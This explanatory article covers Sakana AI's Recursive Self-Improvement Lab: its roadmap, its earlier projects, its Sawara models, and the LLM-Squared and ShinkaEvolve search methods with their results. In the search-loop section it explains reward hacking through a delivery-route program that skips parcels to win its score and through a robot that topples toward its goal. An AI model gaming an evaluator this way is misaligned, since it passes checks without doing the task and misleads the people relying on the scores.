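# Sakana AI's Recursive Self-Improvement Lab

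## What is Sakana AI's new lab, and what does recursive self-improvement mean?

On 5 June 2026, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Lab, a research group that will use AI to redesign AI development. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself and thereby becomes better at making the next improvement. In ordinary AI research, people think up a change to a model, test it and decide whether to keep it. Sakana AI wants AI systems to take over these steps, so that each advance helps produce the next.

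The company's announcement included a history of six projects from 2024 to 2026, a four-phase plan that ends with AI that smaller countries can build for themselves, a short passage on safety and an invitation to apply for jobs. The company presented no new system. It made two main claims, that the six projects are early steps towards AI that improves itself and that such AI needs only modest compute (the computing power used to train and run models and carry out experiments). Japan has strong scientists and engineers but far less compute than the largest cloud companies, and Sakana AI expects this shortage to push its researchers towards more efficient methods. The Decoder called that plausible but still a bet in *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself can break the compute arms race*.

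The lab's researchers work directly with David Ha, Sakana AI's chief executive. According to Sakana AI's job advertisement, they study language models (neural networks that can write prose and code after training on text), world models (which predict what will happen next in an environment) and the self-improvement loop meant to connect the two. Riethmüller points out in *AIs that program themselves* that many AI firms already experiment with recursive self-improvement.

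### The company

David Ha, Llion Jones and Ren Ito founded Sakana AI in July 2023. The company's profile gives their backgrounds. Ha led Google Brain's research team in Tokyo and had earlier run interest-rate trading at Goldman Sachs in Japan. Jones co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design used in modern language models. Ito began in Japan's foreign ministry and later held executive posts at Mercari and Stability AI.

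"Sakana" is Japanese for fish. At a symposium in Tokyo on 26 October 2026, Ha explained that the company chose the name because intelligence lies in the school and not in the single fish (Sakana AI, 2026). Much of the company's research starts from this idea of collective intelligence, from biological evolution, or from both. In 2024, for instance, its researchers used evolutionary methods to merge existing open models into new ones. Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* refers to this earlier work.

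Ha also believes that intelligence grows out of scarcity. At the symposium, he described an experiment from about ten years ago in which he had an AI get a two-legged robot to a goal and let it change the robot's body as well as its brain. When he required a small body and low energy use, the AI designed a little robot that walked like an insect, but when he removed every constraint, it designed a giant with no brain that fell over toward the goal.

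In September 2026 the company introduced a second research group, the Frontier Intelligence Group, which looks for alternatives to today's dominant methods. Sakana AI (2026) wrote at the time that recursive self-improvement is a natural way to look for the next breakthrough, but that it may come from somewhere else.

Sakana AI raised 20 billion yen (about $135 million) in its latest funding round, in November 2025, Firstpost reported. eWEEK's *Sakana AI Becomes Japan's Most Valuable Unicorn* (2025) put the company's valuation after the round at 400 billion yen, then about $2.6 billion. The backers include Japan's three largest banking groups, Google and Nvidia. Jiji Press's *Sakana AI Eyeing Japan, U.S. IPO in Autumn 2027* (2026) reported that the company had begun preparing to list its shares, possibly in both Japan and the United States.

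Until recently Sakana AI was known for research and sold little, but in 2026 it released Sakana Chat, Sakana Translate, the research assistant Sakana Marlin and Sakana Fugu. A sales team began work in earnest in September, according to Sakana AI's *Taking Japan-Born AI Products to the World* (2026). Fugu is the product closest to the school-of-fish idea. According to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*, it is a language model trained specifically to call on other language models, including copies of itself, to work on parts of a task.

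### Where the idea comes from

The best-known early argument for recursive self-improvement comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, and predicted that such machines would design all later machines. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument starts from a machine that already surpasses people and doesn't explain how a weaker program might improve itself to that level.

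Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who became Sakana AI's chief scientific adviser in September 2026, took up that part of the problem as a student. In slides for a talk, Schmidhuber (2017) called Good's remarks informal and his own diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (Schmidhuber, 1987), the "first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI". He is the one claiming to have been first, but the thesis does propose a mechanism, in which a learning system treats every problem as at least two problems: solving it, and improving the strategies it uses to solve it. He wanted to go further, because the way a system improves its strategies can also be improved.

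One of his methods began with genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by altering them, testing the results and keeping the better ones. Because the breeding method is itself a program, he applied genetic programming to itself to breed better ways of breeding programs, then added further levels on top, as he recalled in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (Schmidhuber, 2020). His other method used a small programming language that could extend itself. He reported a few experiments with it, but conceded that they showed no concrete case of self-reference and that the computers of the day were clearly too weak. In *The Next Frontier* (2026), the post that announced his appointment, Sakana AI credited the vision behind this thesis with shaping several of its projects.

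According to Sakana AI's record of the October symposium, Schmidhuber described a recursively self-improving system as one that learns, improves how it learns, then improves how it makes those improvements, and so on. He added that the system must receive a signal of how well it is doing as one of its inputs. Without information about its successes and errors, a network cannot find a better way to use them.

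Plenty of software tries thousands of variants of something and keeps the best, but Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field, held that repeated optimization alone does not establish recursive improvement. The gains have to make the system better at producing further gains. Someone who tries on forty pairs of running shoes will probably find a good pair, but they won't choose the next pair more skilfully unless the process has also made them a better judge of shoes.

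### What exactly improves?

One part of an AI system can change while the others stay the same. A language model's weights are the very large set of numbers that store what it learned in training. A frozen model keeps the same weights while the code around it changes. The scaffold is that surrounding code, together with the prompts and tools that turn the model into an agent. If the scaffold lets the model read, write and run code over many steps, the model and scaffold together are called a coding agent.

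Suppose a company's AI assistant adds up receipts from business trips and often gets the total wrong. A coding agent could rewrite the assistant's scaffold so that it does every sum with a calculator and checks every total against the card statement. Most of the errors would disappear, even though the frozen model inside the scaffold would be no better at arithmetic.

A different approach is to change the training recipe, which covers the choice and order of examples and the formula that turns mistakes into adjustments of the weights. Say a language model suggests starting training with clean printed receipts and adding crumpled ones later. Developers train a new model this way, and it misreads fewer receipts. But the language model that suggested this is unchanged, so it will be no better at coming up with the next idea.

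That changes if the newly trained model takes over the job of suggesting improvements. Each round then produces the model that runs the next, which is what people usually mean by AI that improves itself. But this works only if the new model is better at inventing training methods, which is a rather different skill from reading crumpled receipts.

*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Tang, 2026) describes a small loop of this last kind. The model Qwen3.6-27B designed ways to divide a task among several agents, ran them and judged the results itself. Training on the records of this work then changed the model's weights, and the retrained model did the designing and judging in the next round. After two rounds, its performance per token of output (a token is a word or part of one) was 1.2 to 1.6 times as high on four public tests. That measure also rises when answers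 get shorter, and two rounds are too few to tell whether such gains would grow or fade.

A better scaffold can also carry over into the next round, as long as the agent edits the scaffold it uses. Editing can't remove the limit set by the frozen model, but there may be a lot of room for improvement below it.

### A search loop, step by step

Several of Sakana AI's projects use evolutionary search to find improvements. In each round, the search alters earlier solutions, scores the results and keeps some of them as parents for the next round. A language model usually makes the alterations. Older evolutionary methods changed programs more or less at random, which usually broke them, whereas a language model can read the code and make changes for a reason.

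In a made-up example, a program plans a courier's route for delivering twenty parcels. The evaluator, which is the program or test that scores each candidate, adds up the kilometres. The first program visits the addresses in list order, and its route is 90 km long. The language model writes a variant that always drives to the nearest remaining address, which shortens the route to 70 km. Both programs go into the archive, the stored collection of earlier solutions from which the search picks its next parent. In the next round, the model changes the 70 km program to sort the addresses by neighbourhood first, which lengthens the route to 74 km.

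The archive keeps this program, which a search that kept only its best program would discard. Some rounds later, the search happens to pick it as a parent. The child sorts by neighbourhood, then looks for the shortest path within each one, and its route is only 61 km. The search keeps an archive because a worse program can lead to a better one, as it did here.

Sample efficiency measures how few candidates a search must try before it finds a good one. Sakana AI stresses this quality above all others. A sample-efficient search can still require a lot of computation if each candidate is slow to score. Scoring a delivery route takes a fraction of a second, but if scoring a candidate means training a language model from scratch, trying ten candidates can take far more computation than trying a million routes.

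The result also depends on the evaluator. If it adds up the kilometres but never checks that all the parcels arrive, the search will eventually find a program that skips half the addresses, and that program will get the best score. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Ha's brainless giant, toppling towards its goal, is a fair example.

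### The six earlier projects

These are the projects that Sakana AI listed as the lab's foundations, with the dates it gave:

- LLM-Squared (2024), a collaboration with Oxford and Cambridge, had a language model invent training methods for language models, among them one called DiscoPOP.
- The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a joint project with the University of British Columbia, is a growing family of coding agents that rewrite their own code, and it takes part of its name from the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber's design for a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful.
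- ShinkaEvolve (2025) is open-source software for evolving programs in few attempts, as few as 150 in the example that Sakana AI likes to cite.
- ALE-Agent (2025) writes programs for hard optimization problems, and it took first place in a contest with 804 participants on the programming site AtCoder, using $1,300 worth of compute by Sakana AI's count.
- Digital Red Queen (2026), a collaboration with MIT, has language models write programs that fight one another for control of a simulated computer in the game Core War.
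- The AI Scientist (2024–2026) comes up with research ideas, runs the experiments, writes the papers and reviews them, and *Nature* published the work in March 2026.

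## What does the lab plan to build, and how far has it got?

*The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, Sakana AI's June 2026 announcement, describes a four-phase plan. In the first phase, the lab builds models designed for agents. In the second, it uses them to run The AI Scientist, its automated researcher. In the third, AI agents redesign the models they run on. In the fourth, countries and institutions with little compute build their own advanced AI. Six months after the announcement, the lab is still in the first phase. It planned to start training its first language model in December 2026, and its work with robots has only just begun.

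### The four phases

Sakana AI calls the models of the first phase "agent-native", meaning that developers design them from the start for long tasks with tools, whereas chatbots mainly answer questions. The phase also covers world simulators, in which an agent can try out an action before taking it. The company named no task that the models must manage and no score that they must reach, though releasing one model of each kind would be the obvious way to complete the phase. Other companies' leading models already do long coding jobs, so the "agent-native" label alone is not a demanding standard.

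In the second phase, these models carry out whole research projects on their own and add to scientific knowledge. The phases are not a strict timetable, since Sakana AI published its first AI Scientist in 2024, before it had any agent-native models. It still lacks a link between the AI Scientist and those models. According to Sakana AI, its chief scientist Takuya Akiba said at the Tokyo symposium in October 2026 that his team already uses AI in its research, but probably not the company's own models. It is also unclear how good the research has to be. Passing peer review shows that the system can write an acceptable paper, but a discovery that other scientists build on would show far more.

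The third phase, recursive self-improvement proper, begins when AI agents write, benchmark and verify the code of the models they run on, which starts a cycle of upgrades. AI agents already write a lot of code, so whether this phase has begun depends mostly on how much of the work they do and who decides to keep a change. The company did not set a minimum share or say whether a single upgrade is enough. To show that the gains are recursive, the lab would need at least two rounds of upgrades and a way to measure how good each model is at research.

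Sakana AI calls the fourth phase "democratized AI" and considers it the purpose of the whole plan. It wants self-improvement to become a public good that runs on modest compute. Other countries would benefit only if the lab shared its methods and they had people who could use them. The company has promised to publish openly, including disappointing results. It did not say how many countries would have to benefit or how small a budget would have to be enough, and it set no date for any of the four phases.

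### How the loop should work

The plan depends on a loop in which agent-native models power The AI Scientist, and The AI Scientist builds better agent-native models. Suppose the current model proposes adding more debugging sessions to the training data. Running as The AI Scientist, it trains several small models with different amounts of this data, compares them and picks the best mix. The lab trains its next full-size model on that mix, and the new model is better at debugging. When it takes over as the researcher, fewer of its experiments fail because of faulty code, so it can test more ideas.

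This can go wrong when moving from the small models to the full-size one, because a change that helps a small model doesn't always help a large one. It is also slow. Sakana AI has allowed several months between the start of training and the release of its first small model, and it will have to train from scratch again whenever it changes something as basic as the network's design.

The lab may also be tempted to leave the loop open, because the best models it can rent will probably do better research than a small model of its own. But a rented model wouldn't improve along with Sakana AI's model. To close the loop, the lab needs a model of its own that is good enough at research, or it has to accept worse research for a while.

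At the symposium, David Ha described a wider version of the loop. The lab would train a language model and a world model, have them work together on difficult tasks, and use The AI Scientist to improve both.

### Whom the lab wants to hire

The lab has three teams, which work on language models, world models and recursive self-improvement. In June, Sakana AI was recruiting research scientists from leading labs to look for new laws of machine intelligence or apply evolutionary methods to fields such as cybersecurity. It also wanted engineers who could run large searches across many computers and turn AI-written code into dependable systems.

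By August, Sakana AI was also recruiting pioneers in world models and robot learning. Its advertisement is for people who have already changed the course of AI research. They can take a full-time post or a one-year residency, but must live in Tokyo. People at an earlier stage can apply for four-month internships, for which the lab values ability and drive more than a track record.

The company's advertisement for language-model engineers is more practical. Sakana AI asks for a master's degree and two years of practical work in machine learning, or equivalent experience in place of either, as well as business-level Japanese. Each engineer takes charge of an area, such as a particular skill. They choose tests for it, build training data, try the data on small models and then apply what worked to the large one. AI would have to take over roughly these tasks in the third phase.

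Akiba said he values a team's talent density over its size, and called his own team the most talent-dense he had ever seen. Sakana AI has not published the lab's headcount, budget or available compute, so outsiders can't tell how big the effort is.

### Sawara, a language model from scratch

Akiba announced a series of language models, provisionally named Sakana Sawara, in his talk at the symposium. Sakana AI will do its own pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, usually by predicting what comes next. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, hold a conversation or use tools. Until now the company has mostly done post-training on other developers' models. Its Namazu models, for example, are open models from abroad that it has adapted to Japanese language and culture.

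The company had deliberately avoided pre-training. Ha told the broadcaster CNBC that not spending its money on large models three years ago had been a very strategic decision, according to the Chinese news report *获英伟达投资，Sakana AI CEO称基础模型贬值最快、从零训练已可行* (凤凰网, 2026). He often says that such models lose value faster than almost any other asset in history. He admitted at the symposium that this belief is awkward when he is about to build one, but he thinks training from scratch has now become practical.

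Akiba explained that training data, recipes and software have become easier to get, which makes models cheaper to build. Akiba also said that a company can train a model on its own tools and tasks, and that model sometimes does better than a general model on those tasks.

Sawara's main benefit for self-improvement is control over the whole model. The lab can already retrain the weights of an open model, but it inherits the network's design and whatever the model learned in pre-training. With Sawara, the lab will choose the design and pre-training itself, so The AI Scientist could in principle test a change to any part. Sawara is also meant to be the basis of Sakana AI's products.

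Akiba expects Sawara to join the research gradually. It could be one of the AI systems that help develop its next version, and he hopes its share of the work will grow. He called this "fractional RSI". The term makes clear that people will still do much of the work, but it is also very broad, since it would cover a model that only fixed one bug in its successor's training code.

In November the company moved closer to training a model from scratch. Sakana AI's *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026) introduced a model with 30 billion parameters. Sakana AI started with a model that Nvidia had already pre-trained, continued the pre-training and then did all the post-training. Across 25 tests, its average score was higher than those of Nvidia's own finished version and an Nvidia model about four times the size. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, it scored 73.5,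 while the two Nvidia models scored 29.3 and 36.1. It improved little on questions it had to answer from memory.

These are the company's own measurements, but they suggest that it can improve a model substantially in the later stages of training. For Sawara, it will also have to do the work Nvidia did, designing the network and pre-training the model. The weak result on memory is a reason for caution, because a model learns much of what it knows in pre-training.

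Akiba planned to start pre-training Sawara Small in December 2026 and to release its weights in spring 2027 if everything went smoothly. Ha told CNBC that a larger version would follow later in 2027. On 2 December, Sakana AI still described Sawara as upcoming. The company has not disclosed the size of either model or what the training will cost.

The first customers may have little interest in self-improvement. Ha wants them to be able to run the small model on their own computers. He told TechCrunch that manufacturing and physical AI (AI that controls robots and other machines) remain the long-term vision (Faisal, 2026, *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model*).

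### World models and robots

The idea behind the lab's world models goes back to 1990, when Schmidhuber designed a robot controller with two networks, one to choose actions and one to predict what the robot would sense next. The robot could use these predictions to test a plan before moving. It also earned a reward for finding situations from which the second network could still learn, which gave it an incentive to invent experiments. Schmidhuber called this artificial curiosity.

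In 2018, Schmidhuber and Ha showed that an agent could learn a task inside a "dream" generated by its own world model. Ha told the symposium that the lab's plan to join a language model with a world model doesn't look very different from Schmidhuber's earlier design.

As the company's chief scientific adviser, Schmidhuber now helps to guide the lab. He keeps his existing positions and will travel to Tokyo regularly, so he is not a full-time member. Sakana AI announced his appointment on 24 September 2026 and said in the same post that it was developing its first world models. It hopes manufacturers will use them to plan supply chains and prepare robots for work without expensive trials in the factory.

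Sebastian Risi, a researcher at the lab, told the symposium that robots still have problems with speed and safety. Large language models take too long to decide what a robot should do. Even when robots complete a task, they fail to follow the instructions exactly in 18 to 28% of attempts.

In his design, a small, fast model that handles both images and text proposes many plans. The world model predicts the next few steps of each plan, estimates whether it could work and what might go wrong, and scores how close it gets to the goal. The robot tries only the few plans that pass this check, and the lab uses the results to improve the small model. If the task is to put a cup in a drawer, the world model should reject every plan that leaves out opening the drawer.

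So far this is ordinary improvement, because the method of improving stays the same. Risi therefore wants the newest version of The AI Scientist to redesign the world model too. The lab would use a fixed set of tests to decide which changes to accept.

His colleague Stefania Druga presented the first experiments. One used a simulated robot arm and was done with the AI Robot Association, a Japanese group that Sakana AI has joined. The arm's controller was a fine-tuned version of an existing model, π0.5. At first the arm could not open a drawer or put anything into it. The researchers repeatedly showed the controller where it had failed, and eventually it succeeded. They had not yet tried this on a real arm.

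Another experiment, with robots that change shape to suit the task, did include real hardware. The researchers built a simulation from videos of a real robot, used the simulation to search for a controller, tested that controller on the robot and fed the results back. Druga also connected a microscope and sensors to The AI Scientist, which predicted the best lighting for collecting data and then adjusted the lights.

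Sakana AI published no success rates in its account of these experiments, and it did not report that The AI Scientist had improved a world model, which would be the recursive part. But the experiments show that the lab can pass results from a simulation to a real robot and back, at least in a simple case.

Schmidhuber warned the audience that progress in robotics is slow. By his estimate, computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, or a million times cheaper over thirty years. Walking robots have become perhaps three to five times better in the same period. A world model can reduce the number of physical trials, but the lab still needs some to check the model's predictions.

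### The Frontier Intelligence Group

Sakana AI also has a Frontier Intelligence Group, because the next breakthrough may not come from self-improvement. The group was already growing before the announcement on 18 September 2026. Its members meet regularly, invite researchers from other fields and work on speculative ideas without pressure to raise benchmark scores. Sakana AI says it is looking beyond today's models because they confidently make up facts, struggle with truly new situations and use a great deal of energy. Even if larger versions of these models reached human-level intelligence, the group would still want systems that learn from as little data, or on as little energy, as the brain does.

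The group accepts that a new approach may at first do worse than the one it could eventually replace. Neural networks trailed other methods for decades before overtaking them in the 2010s, and an automated researcher that judged every idea by its first test score would probably have abandoned them long before then. An evolutionary search keeps weaker programs in its archive because they, too, may lead to better ones.

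Several of the group's projects take ideas from the brain. Continuous Thought Machines are networks in which the timing of activity between artificial neurons carries information. Another project trains networks of up to 1,000 layers without backpropagation, the standard method of passing errors back through a network, because the brain can't learn that way. The group has also worked with Nvidia on networks that activate only the necessary neurons, which saves time, memory and energy.

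Robert Tjarko Lange, who spoke for the lab's self-improvement team at the symposium, wants The AI Scientist to work more in this spirit. He compared many of today's automated research systems to "hyperparameter tuning on steroids". Hyperparameters are settings such as how much a network is adjusted after each mistake, and tuning them can improve a score without producing a new idea. Lange would like AI scientists to specialize in different subjects and work with each other and with people.

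He also said that language models learn very little about what a scientist does when an experiment fails, because they learn from published papers, which mostly report results. About 80% of his own research, he said, is trial and error that never appears in the finished paper.

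## How do language models search for better algorithms?

LLM-Squared, from 2024, was Sakana AI's first attempt to have one language model improve the training of others. The model's only task was to write a better formula for teaching a chatbot which answers people prefer. ShinkaEvolve followed in 2025 and can work on almost any program that a computer can score. Neither project retrains the language model, and the prompt is its only source of information about earlier attempts, so the results depend heavily on what the prompt contains.

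### Teaching a model what people prefer

After pre-training, a language model writes fluently, but its answers may be useless or dangerous. To correct this, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which one they prefer. Training on these choices is called preference optimization. The older method trains a second model to predict people's ratings, then rewards the language model for answers that the second model rates highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, known as DPO, that trains the language model directly on the pairs.

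DPO keeps a frozen copy of the model from before this training, the reference model. For each pair of answers it calculates

ρ = log A − log B

Here A is the preferred answer's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the reference model, and B is the same ratio for the rejected answer. The two models start out identical, so ρ starts at 0. If training doubles the preferred answer's probability and halves the rejected answer's, ρ becomes log 2 − log ½, or about 1.39.

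The loss is the number that training tries to make smaller. For DPO it is

loss = log(1 + e^(−βρ))

The setting β controls how close the model must stay to the reference model. With β at 0.05, the loss in this example falls from 0.693 to 0.659. The loss keeps falling as ρ grows, so training keeps pushing the model towards the preferred answers.

By 2024 researchers had proposed many alternatives to DPO. Sakana AI noticed that they often differed only in the loss function, which takes a few lines of code. A language model can write a new loss function quickly, and a program can swap it in without changing the rest of the training.

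### LLM-Squared

In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) first gave GPT-4 the code for several known losses, with the score of each. GPT-4 replied with an idea for a new loss, a name for it and the code. A program checked that the code worked and sent GPT-4 the error message if it didn't. Once a loss passed, the researchers used it in place of DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, keeping every other setting the same. They then tested the trained model on MT-Bench, a test of conversation over several turns that GPT-4 also graded. GPT-4 received the score, along with its earlier losses and their scores, and proposed another loss.

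The researchers first tried the loop on a small image-recognition task. GPT-4 started by tuning a standard technique for preventing overconfident predictions, then switched to a quite different formula based on squared errors, and finally combined the two, which worked better still. Lu and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 was building on its results and not just trying formulas from the literature at random.

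GPT-4 proposed about 100 loss functions for preference optimization. The best seven scored between 7.90 and 7.98 out of 10 on MT-Bench, slightly above DPO's 7.89. With 100 candidates and one noisy test, some will score well by luck, so the researchers also tried the best losses on other tests. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges which of two answers is better, the model trained with the top-scoring loss won 10.7% of its comparisons with GPT-4's own answers, compared with 11.2% for DPO.

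The loss that the researchers named DiscoPOP had come only sixth on MT-Bench, but it did well elsewhere. It blends DPO's loss with another common one, the exponential loss:

loss = (1 − s) · log(1 + e^(−βρ)) + s · e^(−βρ), where s = σ(βρ / 0.05)

The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start of training s is ½, so both losses count equally. As the model learns to favour the preferred answers, s approaches 1 and the exponential loss gets almost all the weight. If the model favours the rejected answers, s approaches 0 and the formula is almost pure DPO.

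Near the start, the DiscoPOP loss can rise even though the model has improved. In the example above, s is 0.8, and the loss goes from 0.85 to 0.88. Training therefore pushes the model slightly the wrong way at first, until ρ is larger and the loss falls again. A person who plotted the curve might well have rejected the formula. Lu and colleagues suggested that the bump could even help, for instance by adding some randomness to training.

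It can also harm training. A model trained to write positive film reviews with β at 0.01 got stuck writing mostly negative ones, and with β at 2.5 or more, training failed completely. GPT-4's search had only used a β of 0.05, so it didn't penalize formulas that failed at other settings.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, DiscoPOP won 13.2% of its comparisons with GPT-4, two percentage points more than DPO. Each figure has a standard error of about one point, so the gap could be due to chance. DiscoPOP did slightly worse than DPO at summarizing Reddit posts but better on film reviews at several settings of β. The researchers picked DiscoPOP after seeing how it did on these tests, which probably inflates its results a little. Still, GPT-4 found a loss about as good as the human-designed ones in roughly 100 tries.

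To close the loop, Lu and colleagues proposed that future work let the newly trained models write the code.

### AlphaEvolve, the system to beat

A prompt has room for 100 short formulas and their scores, but when programs are several hundred lines long, the search has to choose which ones the language model sees. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, keeps its programs in a database and draws a few for each prompt. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes the evaluator.

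Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) reported that their system, AlphaEvolve, had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting for 56 years. They also wrote that it needed only thousands of samples from a language model, whereas their earlier system, FunSearch, had used millions.

Google DeepMind did not release AlphaEvolve's code. Sakana AI wanted an open system that needed even fewer samples than AlphaEvolve, so it built ShinkaEvolve. *Shinka* is Japanese for "evolution".

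### One round of ShinkaEvolve

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) divides the archive into islands, separate groups of programs that all descend from the same starting program. In each round, the system picks an island at random and takes a parent program from it. If all the programs on one island end up using the same approach, another island may still produce a different one. Programs can occasionally move between islands, but each island's best program stays where it is.

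The next step is to choose a parent, which need not be the best program. ShinkaEvolve gives each program i a probability

pᵢ = wᵢ / Σwⱼ, where wᵢ = σ(λ(Fᵢ − median)) · 1/(1 + Nᵢ)

Fᵢ is the program's fitness score, and the median is taken over all the programs on the island. Nᵢ is the number of offspring the program already has. The first factor favours programs with high scores, and a larger λ strengthens this preference. The second factor favours programs that the search has rarely used as parents.

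For example, three programs might have fitness scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and 0, 1 and 4 offspring respectively. The median fitness is 0.5, and λ is 10, the value the researchers used in their runs.

| Fitness | Offspring | Score factor | Offspring factor | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.500 | 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.953 | 1/5 | 0.191 | 0.39 |

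The search picks the middle program most often because the best one already has four offspring. If the middle program has another child and that child is too poor to keep, the middle program's probability of being picked drops to 0.41, and the best program becomes the most likely pick again at 0.47.

A language model then receives the parent's code and scores, along with a few other programs for inspiration, some high-scoring and some chosen at random. It can replace particular lines, rewrite the whole program or combine the parent with a second program. In the circle-packing test described below, replacing lines and rewriting the program each had a 45% chance, and combining programs had a 10% chance. The software rejects any edit that changes code outside the marked parts.

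Language models often propose nearly the same program twice, and scoring a near-copy is wasteful. ShinkaEvolve therefore turns each new program into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the code's content, and compares it with those of the other programs on the island. If the highest similarity is above 0.95, a second language model decides whether the new program is different enough to be worth running.

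ShinkaEvolve also chooses among several language models for each edit. It uses a bandit rule, which favours models whose edits have earned high rewards but gives a bonus to models it has seldom tried. An edit earns a reward of e^d − 1, where d is its improvement in score over its parent or the starting program, whichever scored higher. An edit that scores below that baseline earns nothing. Because the reward is exponential, an improvement of 1 earns about sixteen times as much as an improvement of 0.1 before the software rescales the rewards. The rule can therefore favour a model that occasionally makes a large improvement over one that reliably makes small ones.

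About every ten rounds, ShinkaEvolve has a language model read summaries of the recent programs, identify what the successful ones have in common and write up to five recommendations. It adds these to the prompts for later edits, so an insight from one part of the search can help in other parts.

### Packing 26 circles

ShinkaEvolve's best-known test is to fit 26 circles of any size into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve had raised the best result from 2.634 to 2.635862, and ShinkaEvolve reached 2.635983 after 150 samples. The program it found starts with the circles in a spiral, improves their positions and sizes with a standard optimization method, and occasionally shakes the arrangement to escape dead ends.

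ShinkaEvolve's gain over AlphaEvolve is about 0.005%, so small that how overlaps are checked matters. As *ThetaEvolve* (2025) pointed out, AlphaEvolve's evaluator allows no overlap, while ShinkaEvolve's allows a tiny one. Lange and colleagues shrank every radius by 0.00000001, which removed the overlaps and still left their result ahead of AlphaEvolve's. When they repeated the search with AlphaEvolve's strict check, it reached 2.635978 but needed more samples.

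It is harder to say how much more efficient ShinkaEvolve was, because the "thousands" of samples come from a general description of AlphaEvolve. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) compares systems on this problem but doesn't give the number of rounds for AlphaEvolve.

The default prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found that it contained expert hints, such as to put circles in the corners and to use the optimization tools in SciPy, a free collection of scientific software. ShinkaEvolve found the record packing in all three runs with these hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt.

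The SciPy hint probably helped a lot. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) tested another system on the same problem and identified the first use of SciPy's optimizer as the decisive step. Every run that came within 1% of the target score used the optimizer. In one run, the language model spent 437 generations laying out circles by hand.

### Maths questions, fishing nets and experts

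The second test was to design a scaffold for answering questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The scaffold could call a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, up to ten times per question. ShinkaEvolve ran for 75 generations and tried each candidate three times on the 30 questions from 2024. In the winning scaffold, three "experts" with different styles solve the question, a sceptical reviewer checks each solution and an "editor" writes the final answer, which takes seven calls in total. Lange and colleagues reported that it beat simpler scaffolds and helped on questions from other years and with other models.

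Gideoni and colleagues were less impressed. Three tries at 30 questions give a noisy score, so a search that keeps the highest-scoring scaffold will often keep one that scored well by luck. When Gideoni and colleagues ran the scaffolds ten times each, the scores on the 2024 questions dropped. On the 2025 questions, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold did worse than asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer.

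In the third test, ShinkaEvolve tried to improve ten programs by ALE-Agent, Sakana AI's system for programming contests, over 50 generations each. Their scores rose by about 2.3% on average. In one contest, programs use horizontal and vertical edges to draw a fishing net on a map, aiming to catch as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. ShinkaEvolve made the program store how many fish lie in each area, and added a move that finds a fish on the wrong side of the net and shifts the nearest edge. The new program would have come second in the original contest, and ALE-Agent's fifth. However, most of the changes stayed close to ALE-Agent's approach, and the researchers saw a risk that the search depends too much on its starting program.

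The fourth test comes closest to the lab's purpose, because it improved the training of language models. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. This saves compute, but if the router always picks the same experts, the others learn very little. Developers therefore add a load-balancing loss during training. A widely used version multiplies each expert's share of the tokens by the average probability that the router gives it, then adds up the results. This loss can be low even if a few experts receive almost no tokens.

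ShinkaEvolve started from that loss and added a term to it:

0.1 · s · Σ max(0, τ − fᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the share of tokens that goes to expert i, and τ is a minimum share. With 64 experts, τ is 0.001, while an even split would give each expert about 0.016. Only experts below the minimum add to the loss, each by the amount of its shortfall. The factor s makes the penalty stronger when the router concentrates on a few experts. It ranges from 0.5 for a perfectly even router to 1.5 for one that always chooses the same expert. The software calculates the term for each layer and averages the results.

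Lange and colleagues scored each candidate loss function by training a model with 556 million parameters on 2 billion tokens and measuring how well it predicted text and how evenly it used its experts. Because this took a lot of computation, ShinkaEvolve got only 30 tries. The researchers then used the best loss function to train a model with 2.7 billion parameters on almost 30 billion tokens. In the blog post introducing ShinkaEvolve, Sakana AI reported that average performance on seven tests rose by 1.73% and inefficient routing fell by 5.81%.

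The benefit may not carry over to leading models, because they train on far more text and the larger model tested had much the same design as the small one. But ShinkaEvolve improved a part of language-model training that many people had already worked on, and it needed very few attempts.

Team Unagi also used ShinkaEvolve at the 2025 ICFP Programming Contest, which it won. Teams had 72 hours to write a program that could map an unknown maze from ambiguous hints. According to Sakana AI, a team member had found a good way to translate the maze into logic, but it was too slow for large mazes. ShinkaEvolve worked on that code for 320 trials, for about $60. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2026) reported in *ShinkaEvolve*, their entry for an evolutionary computing award, that this cut the time for a 24-room maze from 127 seconds to 13. People did much of the work, including finding the translation and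 writing the rest of the solver, but the tenfold speedup let the team solve mazes it could not solve before.

### Does the clever search matter?

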